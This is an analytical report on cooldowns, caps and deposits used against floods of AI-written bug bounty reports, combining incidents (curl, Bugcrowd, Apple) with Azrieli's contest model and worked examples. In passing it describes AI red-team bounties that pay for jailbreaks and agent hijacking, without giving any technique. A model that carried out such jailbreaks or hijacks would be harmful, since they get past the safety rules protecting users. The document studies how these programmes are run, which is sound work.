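# Cooldowns after rejected reports in AI bug bounties and red-team programmes

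## What a cooldown is and why report reviewers are overloaded

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company or software project pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in its products. Many run through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host the submission forms and often supply the staff who read the reports. AI-written reports take little effort to produce and now arrive faster than those staff can review them. Some programmes have responded with a cooldown, a period after one or more rejections during which a person may not submit reports. It is unclear whether cooldowns can keep out bad reports without also driving away people who find real flaws, and much depends on who sends the bad reports and why.

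### From submission to payment

The researcher (the usual word for anyone who submits a report, whatever their training) writes up the flaw, ideally with numbered steps and a proof of concept, which is a small program or set of inputs that demonstrates the flaw. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* describes the next steps. An automatic message confirms receipt. Within about two to four business days, an analyst from the platform or the programme's owner triages the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is in a part of the product that the programme covers. A report that passes goes to the owner's team, which takes another four to ten days to confirm the impact. Payment typically comes about two weeks after submission, and the fix and sometimes publication come later.

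Programmes pay more for more severe flaws. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) offers $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one on its public programme. A rejected report earns nothing. A duplicate, which is a valid report of a flaw that someone else reported first, usually earns nothing either. A programme's validity rate is the share of submitted reports that reviewers confirm as real.

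A red-team programme applies the idea to AI systems by having outsiders try to make a model misbehave and report how they did it. What counts as a finding is much less settled here. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which covers much more than flaws in code. The public programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts reports of safety risks that involve no security vulnerability. Because a model may respond differently to the same input, a researcher who hijacks one of OpenAI's AI agents must show that the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) to occasional private campaigns.

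Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* focuses on jailbreaks. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic then scores the answers they extract against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Other programmes are open contests. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes.

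In a conventional bounty, a rejection often means the claimed flaw does not exist, but in an AI programme the model may really have misbehaved, just not badly enough or not in a category the programme pays for. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found the scope often unclear even after careful reading. Google, for instance, defined four kinds of prompt attack and accepted three. A cooldown that treats all rejections alike would penalise people who misread the scope as well as people who sent nonsense.

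### Who pays for an invalid report

In May 2025 a HackerOne user reported a serious flaw in curl, a free data-transfer tool built into billions of devices and programs. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of web traffic depend on each other. The report had everything a reviewer asks for: a modified test server, attack code, launch commands, and output from a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program) that showed a crash inside a named function. It also included a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

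*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, discussed a report that cited a function that did not exist in curl and included a fake debugger session. Stenberg admitted to having wasted "far too much time" on the report, which the project closed as "not applicable".

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each such report occupies three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for thirty minutes to three hours each, a total of between one and a half and twelve hours of skilled work. Eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. Some team members have perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report can use up all the time a volunteer has that week. The sender loses some reputation on HackerOne, which matters a little to an established researcher and hardly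 at all to somebody who can open a new account.

Bug bounties have always received bad reports, but the work of writing a report used to limit their number. Bugcrowd points out that a convincing report once required its author to understand the code, reproduce the problem, build a proof of concept and explain the impact. People who had done all that had some idea whether they were right, and they held back many weak reports that were unlikely to be accepted. This is called self-selection.

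The entry cutoff is the lowest quality of report that a person still chooses to send, and it falls as reports become cheaper to write. As a made-up example, suppose an accepted report pays $5,000 and a report takes $500 worth of work. Sending one makes financial sense only if its chance of acceptance is above one in ten. If an AI system can produce the report for a dollar, the chance only has to be above one in 5,000. The entry cutoff has dropped by a factor of 500, but an hour of the reviewer's time costs the same as before.

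Reviewers can no longer rely much on polished writing to judge a report either. Good writing used to go with careful analysis, as the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes, but now anyone can produce it. The best measurement of this is in *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which classified 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports that involved AI tended to be more complete than others, but were not necessarily more valid. The odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce it, but AI help with the writing made no such difference. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated reproducers (the steps or code meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers. Most of these public reports had nothing to do with security or prize money, so the percentages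 may not apply to bounties.

Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly. According to Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, the reports that burden them are the plausible ones that take a skilled person an hour to disprove. Ellis, who helped to build Bugcrowd's triage queues, explains that reviewers spend the hour because wrongly dismissing a real flaw leaves it open to attackers and discourages its finder from reporting the next one, while a false alarm wastes only an hour. The designers therefore set out never to miss a real flaw, which was practical as long as plausible but wrong reports were rare.

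According to a conference talk that Ellis cites, monthly submissions to Microsoft had risen tenfold, to around 10,000, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. That still leaves about 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix, more than twice the number of reports of all kinds that Microsoft received before the surge. At an hour each, the low end of the talk's range, reviewing them would keep about fifteen engineers busy full time. Volunteers are worse off. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, says that each report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours and that some projects get hundreds at once. Even Google has stopped taking reports on its open-source products, as Markovic (2026) reported in October in *AI slop submissions force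 Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

Valid reports also add to the load, because each takes hours to confirm and then somebody has to fix the flaw. Liu and colleagues found that, among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share that were valid has been rising by almost five percentage points a quarter. Cooldowns won't reduce the work that valid reports create.

### Where the bad reports come from

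In March 2026 Bugcrowd changed its rules after its queue grew by more than 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd investigated the accounts responsible and named three main sources.

The strangest source of reports is security firms that train AI systems. They send thin reports from many accounts and train their models on the verdicts to tell valid findings from invalid ones, so even a rejection is useful to them. Bugcrowd's analysts were in effect labelling data for these firms for free.

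The second source is novices, mostly with new accounts, who submit an AI agent's output without checking it. Many probably mean well. Stenberg thought that a lot of curl's bad reporters believed they were helping. The third source is automated pipelines that send bulk reports with slight variations on a common template. Bugcrowd called this segment smaller but growing. It gave no counts for any of the three sources, which would be useful because a cooldown should affect each very differently.

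### Cooldowns and their neighbours

Programmes have several ways to hold back submissions, and news coverage tends to run them together. They differ mainly in what sets them off.

| Rule | What sets it off | What the submitter loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | One or more rejections | The right to submit, for a limited time |
| Submission cap | The number of reports sent or still open, good or bad | The right to send more until the count falls or a period ends |
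| Fee or deposit | Every submission | Money, though a deposit comes back if the report is valid |
| Reputation threshold | Too weak a track record | Entry to the programme until the record improves |
| Permanent ban | Serious or repeated abuse | The right to submit, for good |

Apple's rules show why the difference between a cap and a cooldown matters. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes a limit, in force since June, on how many reports each researcher may have open at once. Bynario, a seven-person startup in Milan, reached the limit after ChatGPT helped it identify more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks. This at first kept Bynario from reporting a flaw in the system's screen-sharing feature, which Apple later fixed, crediting the firm's founder. The limit applied because the team had sent many reports, not because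 Apple had rejected any. A cooldown would not have affected Bynario as long as Apple kept accepting its reports. Apple also has a rule much closer to a cooldown, which lets it pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated AI findings that the researcher never validated.

Deposits use money instead of time to discourage bad reports. According to Code4rena's *Bounties* page, each report requires a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency worth about $25, which the platform keeps if the report is invalid. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen suggests about $100, with generous refunds for honest mistakes. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it rather hostile for an open project to demand one. A deposit costs every sender the same amount, whereas the effect of a cooldown depends on what the person would otherwise have submitted. Thirty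 days can mean several lost bounties for a busy researcher with a good record, but no loss for the owner of a throwaway account.

In practice the types mix. GitHub now sets a threshold based on Signal, HackerOne's score for the average reputation a researcher earns per report. Under HackerOne's rules, researchers below a programme's threshold get three trial reports. Submitting the third starts a 90-day pause, before anyone has judged that report, and HackerOne lifts the pause early if a report proves valid. The pause acts like a cooldown for anyone whose trial reports all fail, though strictly it isn't one, because it isn't triggered by a rejection.

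### Fewer bad reports, and at what cost

The validity rate alone cannot show both whether a cooldown reduces bad reports and whether it also reduces good ones. For example, a programme might receive 100 reports a month, 10 of them valid, and then 40 reports, 8 of them valid, in the month after it introduces a cooldown. The validity rate has doubled, the reviewers have 60 fewer reports to read, and two real flaws have gone unreported. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what those flaws are. The programme's records will show the first two effects clearly but hardly show the third, because they don't include reports that nobody sent.

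Ellis makes roughly this complaint about restrictions on who may submit, which he accepts only as a way to gain time. A real flaw is a risk whoever finds it, and shutting out the finder doesn't remove it. This is a strong argument against any rule that blocks many good reports, but it doesn't establish whether cooldowns block many.

A cooldown can act through deterrence and incapacitation. It deters Ana, who keeps a doubtful finding to herself because a rejection would shut her out for thirty days. Ben sends his doubtful finding and gets a rejection, so the rule incapacitates him by stopping him from reporting any finding, good or bad, for the next thirty days.

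Deterrence is more attractive than incapacitation because it makes up for some of the effort that AI has removed from reporting, and it should discourage the weakest reports first. But it works only if submitters know the rule, care about the lost time and can tell a doubtful report from a sound one. A novice who trusts an AI agent can't tell the difference, and a firm that submits reports to collect verdicts as training data may not care about the lost time. Incapacitation doesn't depend on the submitter's judgement. However, the platform must be able to recognise the same person behind a new account, and shutting people out helps only if most of them would have sent more bad reports.

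Reviewers also make mistakes. They usually favour better reports but sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, so a skilled researcher with a sound report can get the same thirty-day cooldown as Ben. A researcher who has seen this happen may start to hold back sound reports as well as doubtful ones.

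## Theory: a repeated contest in which losers sit out a round

Azrieli (2024), in *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, studied the same trade-off by modelling a repeated contest in which entrants who lose must sit out the next round. He found that this rule discourages weak entries when the prizes are large, but that the organiser also loses some of the best ones.

Azrieli, an economist at Ohio State University, mainly had research grants in mind. He notes that consulting firms such as McKinsey and Bain also make rejected job applicants wait before reapplying. He illustrates the underlying problem with the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, when BP asked the public how to seal its ruptured well. About 123,000 people responded, and more than 100 experts reviewed more than 43,000 suggestions but found little of use.

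### Who enters when losing is cheap

In the model, each member of a large population has one new idea per round and decides whether to enter it in the contest. The list below gives the model's quantities, with values from one of Azrieli's examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | What a winner gains | 50 |
| C | What a rejected entrant loses, such as wasted work | 1 |
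| δ | How much a gain next round is worth compared with the same gain now | 0.97 |
| k | Prizes per round, as a share of the population | 0.1 |
| F(Q) | The share of ideas whose quality is below Q | depends on Q |
| W | The chance that an idea wins, given its quality and its rivals | depends on both |

Azrieli's model assumes that people know the quality of their own ideas and reviewers don't, though the results still hold if people have only a rough estimate. The quality of a person's idea in one round is unrelated to the quality of their earlier ones. An idea is more likely to win if it is better or has fewer rivals. The number of prizes is fixed, whereas a bug bounty normally pays for every valid report. In the numerical examples, a reviewer's score is the idea's true quality plus a random error, and the highest scores win.

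Ideally, only people with the best 10% of ideas would enter, so every entry would win and reviewers would have nothing to sort. But this can't last, because once every entry wins, people with mediocre ideas have good reason to enter too.

Without a bar, an entrant gains V with probability W and loses C with probability 1 − W. Entering is worthwhile if W × V is at least (1 − W) × C, which rearranges to:

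W ≥ C/(C + V)

In the example, this break-even chance is 1/51, or about 2%. If the prize were 500 instead of 50, it would be about 0.2%. As the prize grows, the break-even chance approaches zero, and in the limit everybody enters, however poor their idea.

Only the ratio of V to C matters here, with or without a bar, so lowering the cost of entry has the same effect as raising the prize. Azrieli's results about large prizes therefore also apply to low entry costs, which AI has brought to bug bounties.

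This contest has a single outcome. If everybody raises their entry cutoff, the weakest entrant has a better idea and faces fewer rivals, and so is more likely to win. This probability increases continuously from zero to one as the cutoff rises, so it equals C/(C + V) at exactly one cutoff.

There is some evidence that noisy review attracts entries. In *Grantmaking, grading on a curve, and the paradox of relative evaluation*, Adda and Ottaviani (2024) predicted that a research field with noisier review would attract more grant applications. Azrieli's contest without a bar is essentially a special case of their model. They tested the prediction on a change in how the European Research Council divides its budget between fields, and found that a field whose review was noisier by one standard deviation received 0.4 standard deviations more applications. However, the budget moved between fields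 in that case, which can't happen in Azrieli's model.

### What a missed round costs

With the bar in place, rejection costs an entrant C and also the chance to enter next time. To put a value on that chance, let x be the total that an eligible person can expect to gain from this round and all later ones, with later gains discounted by δ per round. If the person will be eligible next round, their future is worth δx today. If they must sit that round out, they are eligible one round later and their future is worth δ²x. The cost of the bar is the difference:

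δx − δ²x = δ(1 − δ)x

This cost simply adds to C, so the break-even condition becomes:

W ≥ (C + δ(1 − δ)x) / (C + δ(1 − δ)x + V)

Solving Azrieli's equations with the example's values gives an x of about 158. A player who misses a round then loses about 4.6, so a rejected player loses 5.6 in total instead of 1, and the break-even chance of winning rises from 2% to about 10%. Suppose Ana has an idea with a 5% chance of winning. Without the bar, her expected gain from entering is 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1, or about 1.6. The bar subtracts another 0.95 × 4.6, leaving an expected loss of about 2.8, so Ana waits for a better idea.

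The value of x depends on the prize. Let Win and Rej be a person's chances of winning and of being rejected in a round for which they are eligible, judged before they know how good that round's idea is. Then:

x = (Win × V − Rej × C) / ((1 − δ)(1 + δ × Rej))

The numerator is the average gain from one round. Dividing by 1 − δ adds up the gains from all future rounds, and the last factor accounts for the rounds the person sits out. Since x grows roughly in proportion to V, so does the loss from missing a round. A larger prize therefore makes entering more tempting but also increases the loss from a rejection.

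Azrieli shows that the break-even chance therefore stays above kδ/(1 + kδ), however large the prize. In the example, this lower limit is 0.097/1.097, or about 8.8%. With a prize of 500, people would enter at a 0.2% chance without a bar, but would need about 9% with one.

To prove that no plan beats such a cutoff, Azrieli compares entering with waiting in a single round, assuming that the person follows the same cutoff in every later round. If departing from the cutoff in one round never helps, then no more complicated plan helps either, by a theorem of David Blackwell.

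### Fewer rivals

The bar also removes people from the contest, and this makes entering more attractive for those who remain. Azrieli studies a steady state, in which the same share of people is eligible every round. Call this share α. Of the eligible people, a share 1 − F(Q) have ideas above the entry cutoff and enter them, so there are α(1 − F(Q)) entries. Of these, k win and the rest lose. The losers sit out the next round and everyone else is eligible, so a constant α requires:

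α = 1 − (α(1 − F(Q)) − k), which gives α = (1 + k)/(2 − F(Q))

If 58% of eligible people enter, for example, the eligible share is 1.1/1.58, or about 70%.

A person deciding whether to enter a weak idea therefore has more to lose from rejection but is also less likely to be rejected. Either effect can be larger, so in some cases the cooldown leads people to enter worse ideas than they would without it.

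When V is large enough, the loss from being barred outweighs the benefit of facing fewer rivals, so the bar raises the entry cutoff. Without a bar, the break-even chance falls towards zero as V grows, and the entry cutoff falls with it, without limit. With a bar, an entrant in the example always needs a chance of winning above 8.8%. A very poor idea has almost no chance, even when 30% of its potential rivals are sitting out, so the cutoff can't fall below a certain level. The proof gives no formula for how large V has to be for the bar to raise the cutoff.

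A prize of 50 is large enough in the example. Azrieli presents the outcome as graphs, and solving the equations behind them gives these approximate figures:

| | No bar | One-round bar |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even chance of winning | 2% | 10% |
| People eligible in a given round | 100% | 70% |
| Eligible people who enter | 81% | 58% |
| Entries, as a share of the whole population | 81% | 40% |
| Entries that win | 12% | 25% |

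The bar halves the reviewers' work and doubles the success rate. If everyone were eligible, people choosing not to enter weak ideas (deterrence) would cut entries from 81% to 58% of the population. Entries fall further, to 40%, because 30% of people aren't allowed to enter (incapacitation). Deterrence therefore accounts for a little over half of the reduction.

Entrants as a group also gain from the bar, because the number of prizes stays the same and fewer people bear the loss from a failed entry. The average gain per person per round rises from about 4.3 to 4.7.

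Azrieli proves that at least one steady state exists if V/C is at least (1 − k)/2k, which is 4.5 in the example. If there is more than one, the same rule might lead to different outcomes. He proves there is only one if V/C is at least 1/(k(1 − δ)), given some conditions on the spread of quality and on the reviewers' errors. In the example, that requires a prize of at least 333, so the proof doesn't cover a prize of 50, although Azrieli's graph for this case shows only one steady state.

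### More awards for middling ideas

When making losers sit out a round raises the entry cutoff, the worst ideas can't win because nobody enters them. Azrieli finds that the best ideas also win less often, so awards move from both ends of the quality range towards the middle.

In the example, an idea in the top 1% has about a 49% chance of winning without the bar. With the bar, this rises to 62% when its owner is eligible, because there are fewer rivals. But the owner sits out 30% of the time, so the overall chance falls to about 44%. The bar raises an average idea's overall chance from about 7% to 9%.

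Weaker competition does little to help the very best ideas, because they would probably have won anyway, but they lose as much as any other idea when their owners have to sit out. The proof requires that reviewers rarely make very large errors, which is true if their errors follow a bell curve.

Roughly the best 6% of ideas win less often with the bar than without it. There are enough prizes for the best 10%, so more than half of the ideas that ought to win are worse off. The average quality of the winners still rises in this example, because the weakest winners have gone.

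Whether this is an improvement depends on what the organiser values. A funder that mainly wants to avoid wasting money on poor projects should like the result. But Azrieli concludes that the bar is counterproductive if an idea's value rises steeply with its quality, so that one outstanding idea is worth more than dozens of decent ones.

If the bar instead lowers the entry cutoff, as it may when prizes are small, the organiser faces no such trade-off, because the winners are worse on any measure that rewards quality.

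### When to bar people, and for how long

Azrieli also considers a rule that bars only people whose entry scored below a fixed mark, rather than everyone who loses. This mark can be much lower than the score needed to win. The large-prize result still holds as long as there would be more entries than prizes if every eligible person entered. People with very poor ideas would still be almost certain to be barred if they entered, which is enough to deter them.

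This version looks more promising for an organiser who worries about losing good people. In the example, the owner of a top-1% idea has a 38% chance of having to sit out under the ordinary bar. If the bar applied only to entries that scored below the quality of an average idea, that chance would fall to about 7%. The owner of the weakest idea that anyone would enter without a bar would still have about a 71% chance of sitting out. Azrieli doesn't work out which mark is best, and a lower one removes fewer people but also deters fewer doubtful entries.

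At the other extreme, the organiser could bar everyone who entered the previous round, including the winners. In the first version of the paper, Azrieli showed that, with the same rivals, people are choosier about entering under this rule than when only losers sit out. But the rule also leaves fewer rivals, so the entry cutoff could be higher or lower. In the revised version, Azrieli notes that the winners are typically worse than under rules that use the reviewers' verdicts.

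Azrieli confirms that a person facing given rivals becomes choosier as the bar gets longer, because someone who risks missing fifty rounds should wait for an excellent idea. But a very long bar also removes so many people that those who remain hardly have to compete, so it may not make people more careful overall.

In one of the paper's examples, lengthening the bar first lowers the share of eligible people who enter, then raises it. The example uses a prize of 20, a δ of 0.85 and bars of one, five and fifty rounds. Solving the equations again shows that about 47% of people enter when there is no bar. About 39% of eligible people enter with a one-round bar, and about a third with a five-round bar. With a fifty-round bar, the share rises to about 57%, so people are less selective than with no bar, but only about a fifth of the population is eligible.

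As losers are barred for even longer, the eligible share shrinks towards k, just enough people to fill the prizes. Almost all of them enter and almost all of them win, so the result is close to a lottery. Azrieli proves this by contradiction. If people kept to some minimum quality however long the bar, the number of entries would shrink until it matched the number of prizes, and everyone who entered would be sure to win. People with ideas below the minimum would then want to enter too.

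The effect of a bar also depends on whether it is periodically reset. The first version of the paper sketches a scheme with two contests a year, in which losing the first bars a person from the second, but all bars lapse in January. When prizes are very large, every eligible person enters the second contest because losing it carries no penalty, and only the first retains some self-selection. With k at 0.1, average entries approach 55% of the population. That is fewer than the 100% who would enter without a bar, but more than would enter if the bar carried over from year to year.

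### Abler people hold back more

Azrieli then drops the assumption that everyone is equally good at producing ideas and splits people into a more able group, whose ideas tend to be better, and a less able group. Reviewers judge each idea without knowing who sent it. Both groups use the same entry cutoff when losers don't have to sit out a round, because the decision to enter depends only on the idea in hand. If losers do have to sit out, the more able group uses a higher cutoff than the less able group.

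They do so because they have more to lose. In the proof, Azrieli imagines an abler person who enters as often as a less able one. The abler person wins more often and is rejected less often, so being eligible is worth at least as much to them as to the less able person, and probably more if they choose their own cutoff.

Suppose that being eligible is worth 200 to Ana and 100 to Ben, with the prize still at 50 and the other values unchanged. Ana loses 5.8 by missing a round, and Ben loses 2.9. Ana therefore needs about a 12% chance of winning to enter, while Ben needs about 7%. If each has an idea with a 10% chance of winning, only Ben submits his.

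A cooldown deters the people whose ideas are best on average more than it deters the worst submitters. Ana holds back only her weaker ideas, so the organiser may lose little, but some of them are better than ideas that Ben still enters. The first version of the paper shows that, when prizes are large enough, both groups are choosier than they would be without a cooldown.

### Fees and quotas

Azrieli has two objections to the obvious alternative, an entry fee. The first is that a fixed fee loses its effect as prizes grow. In the example, charging every entrant 4.1 would raise the break-even chance to 10%, the same as the one-round bar. With a prize of 500, that fee would give a break-even chance of only 1%, and the organiser would have to charge about 49 to get back to 10%. The bar needs no such adjustment, because the value of the next contest, which losers miss, rises with the prize.

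The other objection is that fees may keep out the wrong people, since 4.1 is a trivial sum to some entrants and a serious one to others. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) makes a similar point about the submission fees that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge. A fee selects the authors who value submitting most, and they have the best papers only if authors with better papers also value submitting more.

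A bar also has this problem, because waiting is harder for some people than for others. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, studied journals whose authors differ in how easily they can pay and wait. The journals did best by combining moderate fees with moderate delays. The result doesn't carry over directly, because Cotton's delays apply to every author and Azrieli's bar applies only to those who lose, but it does suggest that an organiser could use both a fee and a bar.

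Another option is to bar the work instead of the person. In *The Academic Review Process*, Azar proposed that journals stop considering a paper after a certain number of rejections. This would not affect an author's other papers, but would do little to stop somebody who can produce a new one in minutes.

Quotas are a more serious alternative to bars. A quota limits how many times a person may enter over a long period, whether they win or lose, much like the submission caps in some bounty programmes. Suppose everyone may enter ten times in a hundred rounds. A sensible person saves those entries for their ten best ideas, and if everyone does this, the entries come close to the ideal of the best 10%. Economists call the general method "linking decisions" because using an entry now leaves one fewer for later.

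*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment by Engelmann and Grimm in which a variant of the method produced close to the best possible gains, as the theory predicted.

In the first version of the paper, Azrieli pointed out that linking many rounds through a quota can bring a contest close to the ideal, while a long bar ruins it. A quota treats lucky and unlucky entrants alike and leaves everyone with entries to use carefully. A long bar makes a person's access depend on the reviewers' errors and leaves so few competitors that nobody needs to be careful.

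Under a quota, people who prefer gains now to gains later will be tempted to use up their entries early. Frankel's *Discounted quotas* (2016) dealt with this by fixing the expected discounted number of uses, so that later uses count for less. Azrieli thinks that an organiser would need a similar adjustment here and that the resulting contest would be hard to analyse, and he leaves a careful comparison to future work. A simple quota also suits a population in which everyone has good ideas equally often, which wasn't the case with Bynario, whose run of macOS findings hit Apple's cap.

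### What the model leaves out

Azrieli regards the assumption that quality is drawn afresh each round as his most restrictive. Under it, entrants can't learn from a rejection, improve with practice, or revise a rejected idea and enter it again. If beginners do learn by entering, barring losers does further harm that isn't included in the model, because it slows the progress of people who might have become good.

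The model also leaves out effort, since people receive their ideas and can't work harder to get better ones. The first version of the paper sketches how to add a choice between high and low effort but doesn't solve the extended model. The answer isn't obvious, because a harsher penalty for rejection encourages people to prepare entries more carefully while weaker competition encourages them to take less care. This is a large gap for AI-written reports, since organisers most want submitters to put effort into checking them.

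Azrieli lists several simplifying assumptions. Every prize has the same value, and winning is worth as much to someone with a poor idea as to someone with an excellent one. Everyone also discounts the future at the same rate, though someone near the end of a career may care much less about missing a round than someone at the start.

In Azrieli's model, reviewers judge entries the same way with or without the bar. Real reviewers might hesitate to reject a borderline entry if they know its author will then have to sit out, which would weaken the bar. They might also judge more accurately with half as many entries to read, which would make the bar fairer.

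He also deliberately doesn't say what the organiser wants, so none of the results identifies a best policy. He compares rules by the number of entries, the quality of the winners and the welfare of the entrants, and an organiser has to decide how much each matters.

Finally, the results describe a contest in a steady state, and in the paper's first version Azrieli says he doesn't know whether a contest would reach one after introducing a bar. In the first round under the new rule, nobody is sitting out yet, so people have more to lose from rejection while all their rivals are still eligible. They should be choosier then than later, so an organiser who judges the bar by its first few weeks could overestimate how much it deters.

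## Theory: which assumptions hold in a bug bounty

As in the contest Azrieli modelled, the same people submit to bug bounties repeatedly, and reviewers make mistakes. But most bounties have no fixed budget, which makes cooldowns look better than they do in his model. Other differences make cooldowns look worse. Many submitters can't judge their own reports, and they can save reports up, send several at once or open new accounts.

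### Prizes without a fixed budget

A bounty programme normally posts a price and pays it for every valid report, so its payouts can grow with the number of reports that qualify. Google paid $17 million in 2025, more than double what it paid four years earlier, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Sprague (2026), who runs HackerOne, writes in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that researchers earned more than $47 million on the platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than the year before. A red-team contest with a fixed prize pool, such as Gray Swan's $300,000, is closer to Azrieli's case.

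In Azrieli's contest, barring people after a rejection increases the loss from a rejection, but it also removes rivals, which can tempt others to enter worse ideas. Without a fixed budget, that temptation mostly goes away, because the number of people barred doesn't affect whether a report is true. Missing a round still adds to C, the loss from a rejection, for anyone who expects to profit from the programme. So a bar can only raise the entry cutoff or leave it unchanged, whatever the size of the prize. Azrieli's proof that the cutoff rises covers only large prizes.

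His warning about very long bars also mostly doesn't apply to bug bounties. In his contest, even a hopeless idea wins once there are as many prizes as eligible people, whereas a false bug report earns nothing even if its sender is the only person left in the programme. Long bars still shut out many people, but they give those who remain no reason to become careless.

Duplicates bring some rivalry back because they usually go unpaid. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, therefore treat the search for each serious flaw as a race. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. AI tools have since made them common in places that hardly had any. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that reports rose from two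 or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Tarreau said most were now correct, but different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had not happened before. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blames the duplicates on people finding the same things with the same tools.

If a cooldown made some of the people looking for a flaw sit out, the others would be more likely to report it first. This could encourage reports of real flaws that are easy to find. It couldn't encourage false reports in the same way, because even with no competitors, a report that is 60% likely to be valid has at most a 60% chance of payment.

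### Submitters who cannot rank their own reports

A cooldown deters only people who can tell their better reports from their worse ones. Azrieli's results allow for rough estimates of a report's quality, but the estimates must be at least somewhat informative.

Many submitters seem to know very little about whether their reports are valid. Sprague describes a rise in plausible findings that the senders never confirmed were exploitable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most bugs reported to the kernel's security team are ordinary bugs whose reporters misunderstood what counts as a security problem. It also warns that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it.

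*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gives an idea of what an AI tool produces when nobody checks its output. Three AI models each made 18 attempts to find known bugs, three for each of six bugs. GPT-5.5, the most successful, proposed 16 candidate bugs and found the assigned one five times. Kimi K2, which cost about 20 cents an attempt, proposed 21 candidates and never found the assigned bug. These figures aren't error rates, because some of the other candidates may have been real bugs outside the test. But someone who submitted every candidate would not have known which to hold back.

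*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found results ranging from the precision of a human expert to large numbers of invalid reports. A person who submits a tool's output unchecked is roughly as accurate as the tool, and can't tell which reports are more likely to be valid.

A cooldown can't deter such a person at all. The proof is short. Suppose that Ben thinks each of his reports has the same chance p of acceptance. His expected gain from sending one, ignoring the bar, is:

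g = pV − (1 − p)C

If g is negative, he sends nothing with or without a bar. If g is positive, let x be what he can expect in total, now and later, if he sends a report whenever he is eligible. He wins with probability p and can send again next round. Otherwise he loses and can send again the round after. So:

x = g + pδx + (1 − p)δ²x, which gives x = g / ((1 − δ)(1 + δ(1 − p)))

This is positive because g is. Now suppose Ben waits a round before sending anything. He earns nothing that round and is then in the same position, with a report no better than the one he held back. That plan is worth δx today, which is less than x. Since waiting one round never helps, the theorem of Blackwell's that Azrieli used implies that no more complicated plan of waiting helps either.

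Making the bar longer doesn't change Ben's decision. It replaces δ² with a smaller number, which lowers x but leaves it positive, so he still does worse by waiting. He sends a report whenever p is above C/(C + V), as he would without a cooldown. The bar only incapacitates him, by keeping him out after each rejection.

The argument depends on what Ben believes, and he may be badly wrong. If he thinks each report has a 90% chance of being valid when the true chance is 3%, he sends them all. He might eventually learn from repeated rejections, but he would get those without a cooldown too. Firms that collect verdicts as training data have even less reason to wait.

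### Ninety weak submitters and ten skilled ones

Real programmes contain both people like Ben and people who know their work, so the following example includes both. The numbers are invented. The results here and in the rest of the section are this report's own calculations, which are based on Azrieli's equations but leave out rivals.

An accepted report pays $1,000, a rejected one costs its sender $20, and δ is 0.97. Everyone has one report a round, and anyone whose report is rejected can't submit in the next round. Ninety people are like Ben, and each of their reports has a 3% chance of being valid. Ten are like Ana. Half of Ana's reports have a 90% chance of being valid and half have a 20% chance, and she knows which are which. For now, reviewers make no mistakes.

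Without a bar, the break-even chance is 20/1,020, or about 2%, so everybody sends everything. With the bar, Ben's x is about $182 and missing a round costs him about $5.30. That raises his break-even chance to about 2.5%, which is still below 3%, so he keeps sending reports, as the proof implies.

Ana has much more to lose. If she sends only her strong reports, her x is about $14,300 and a missed round costs her about $415. Her break-even chance is then 435/1,435, or about 30%, so she doesn't send her 20% reports. Sending everything would lower her x to about $12,600.

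The table gives per-round averages for the whole group once they have stabilised. The last column shows the results for a five-round bar.

| | No bar | One-round bar | Five-round bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports from weak submitters | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Invalid reports from weak submitters | 87.3 | 44.3 | 14.9 |
| Valid reports from skilled submitters | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Invalid reports from skilled submitters | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
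| All reports | 100 | 50.4 | 19.4 |
| All valid reports | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Validity rate | 8.2% | 11.2% | 21.0% |

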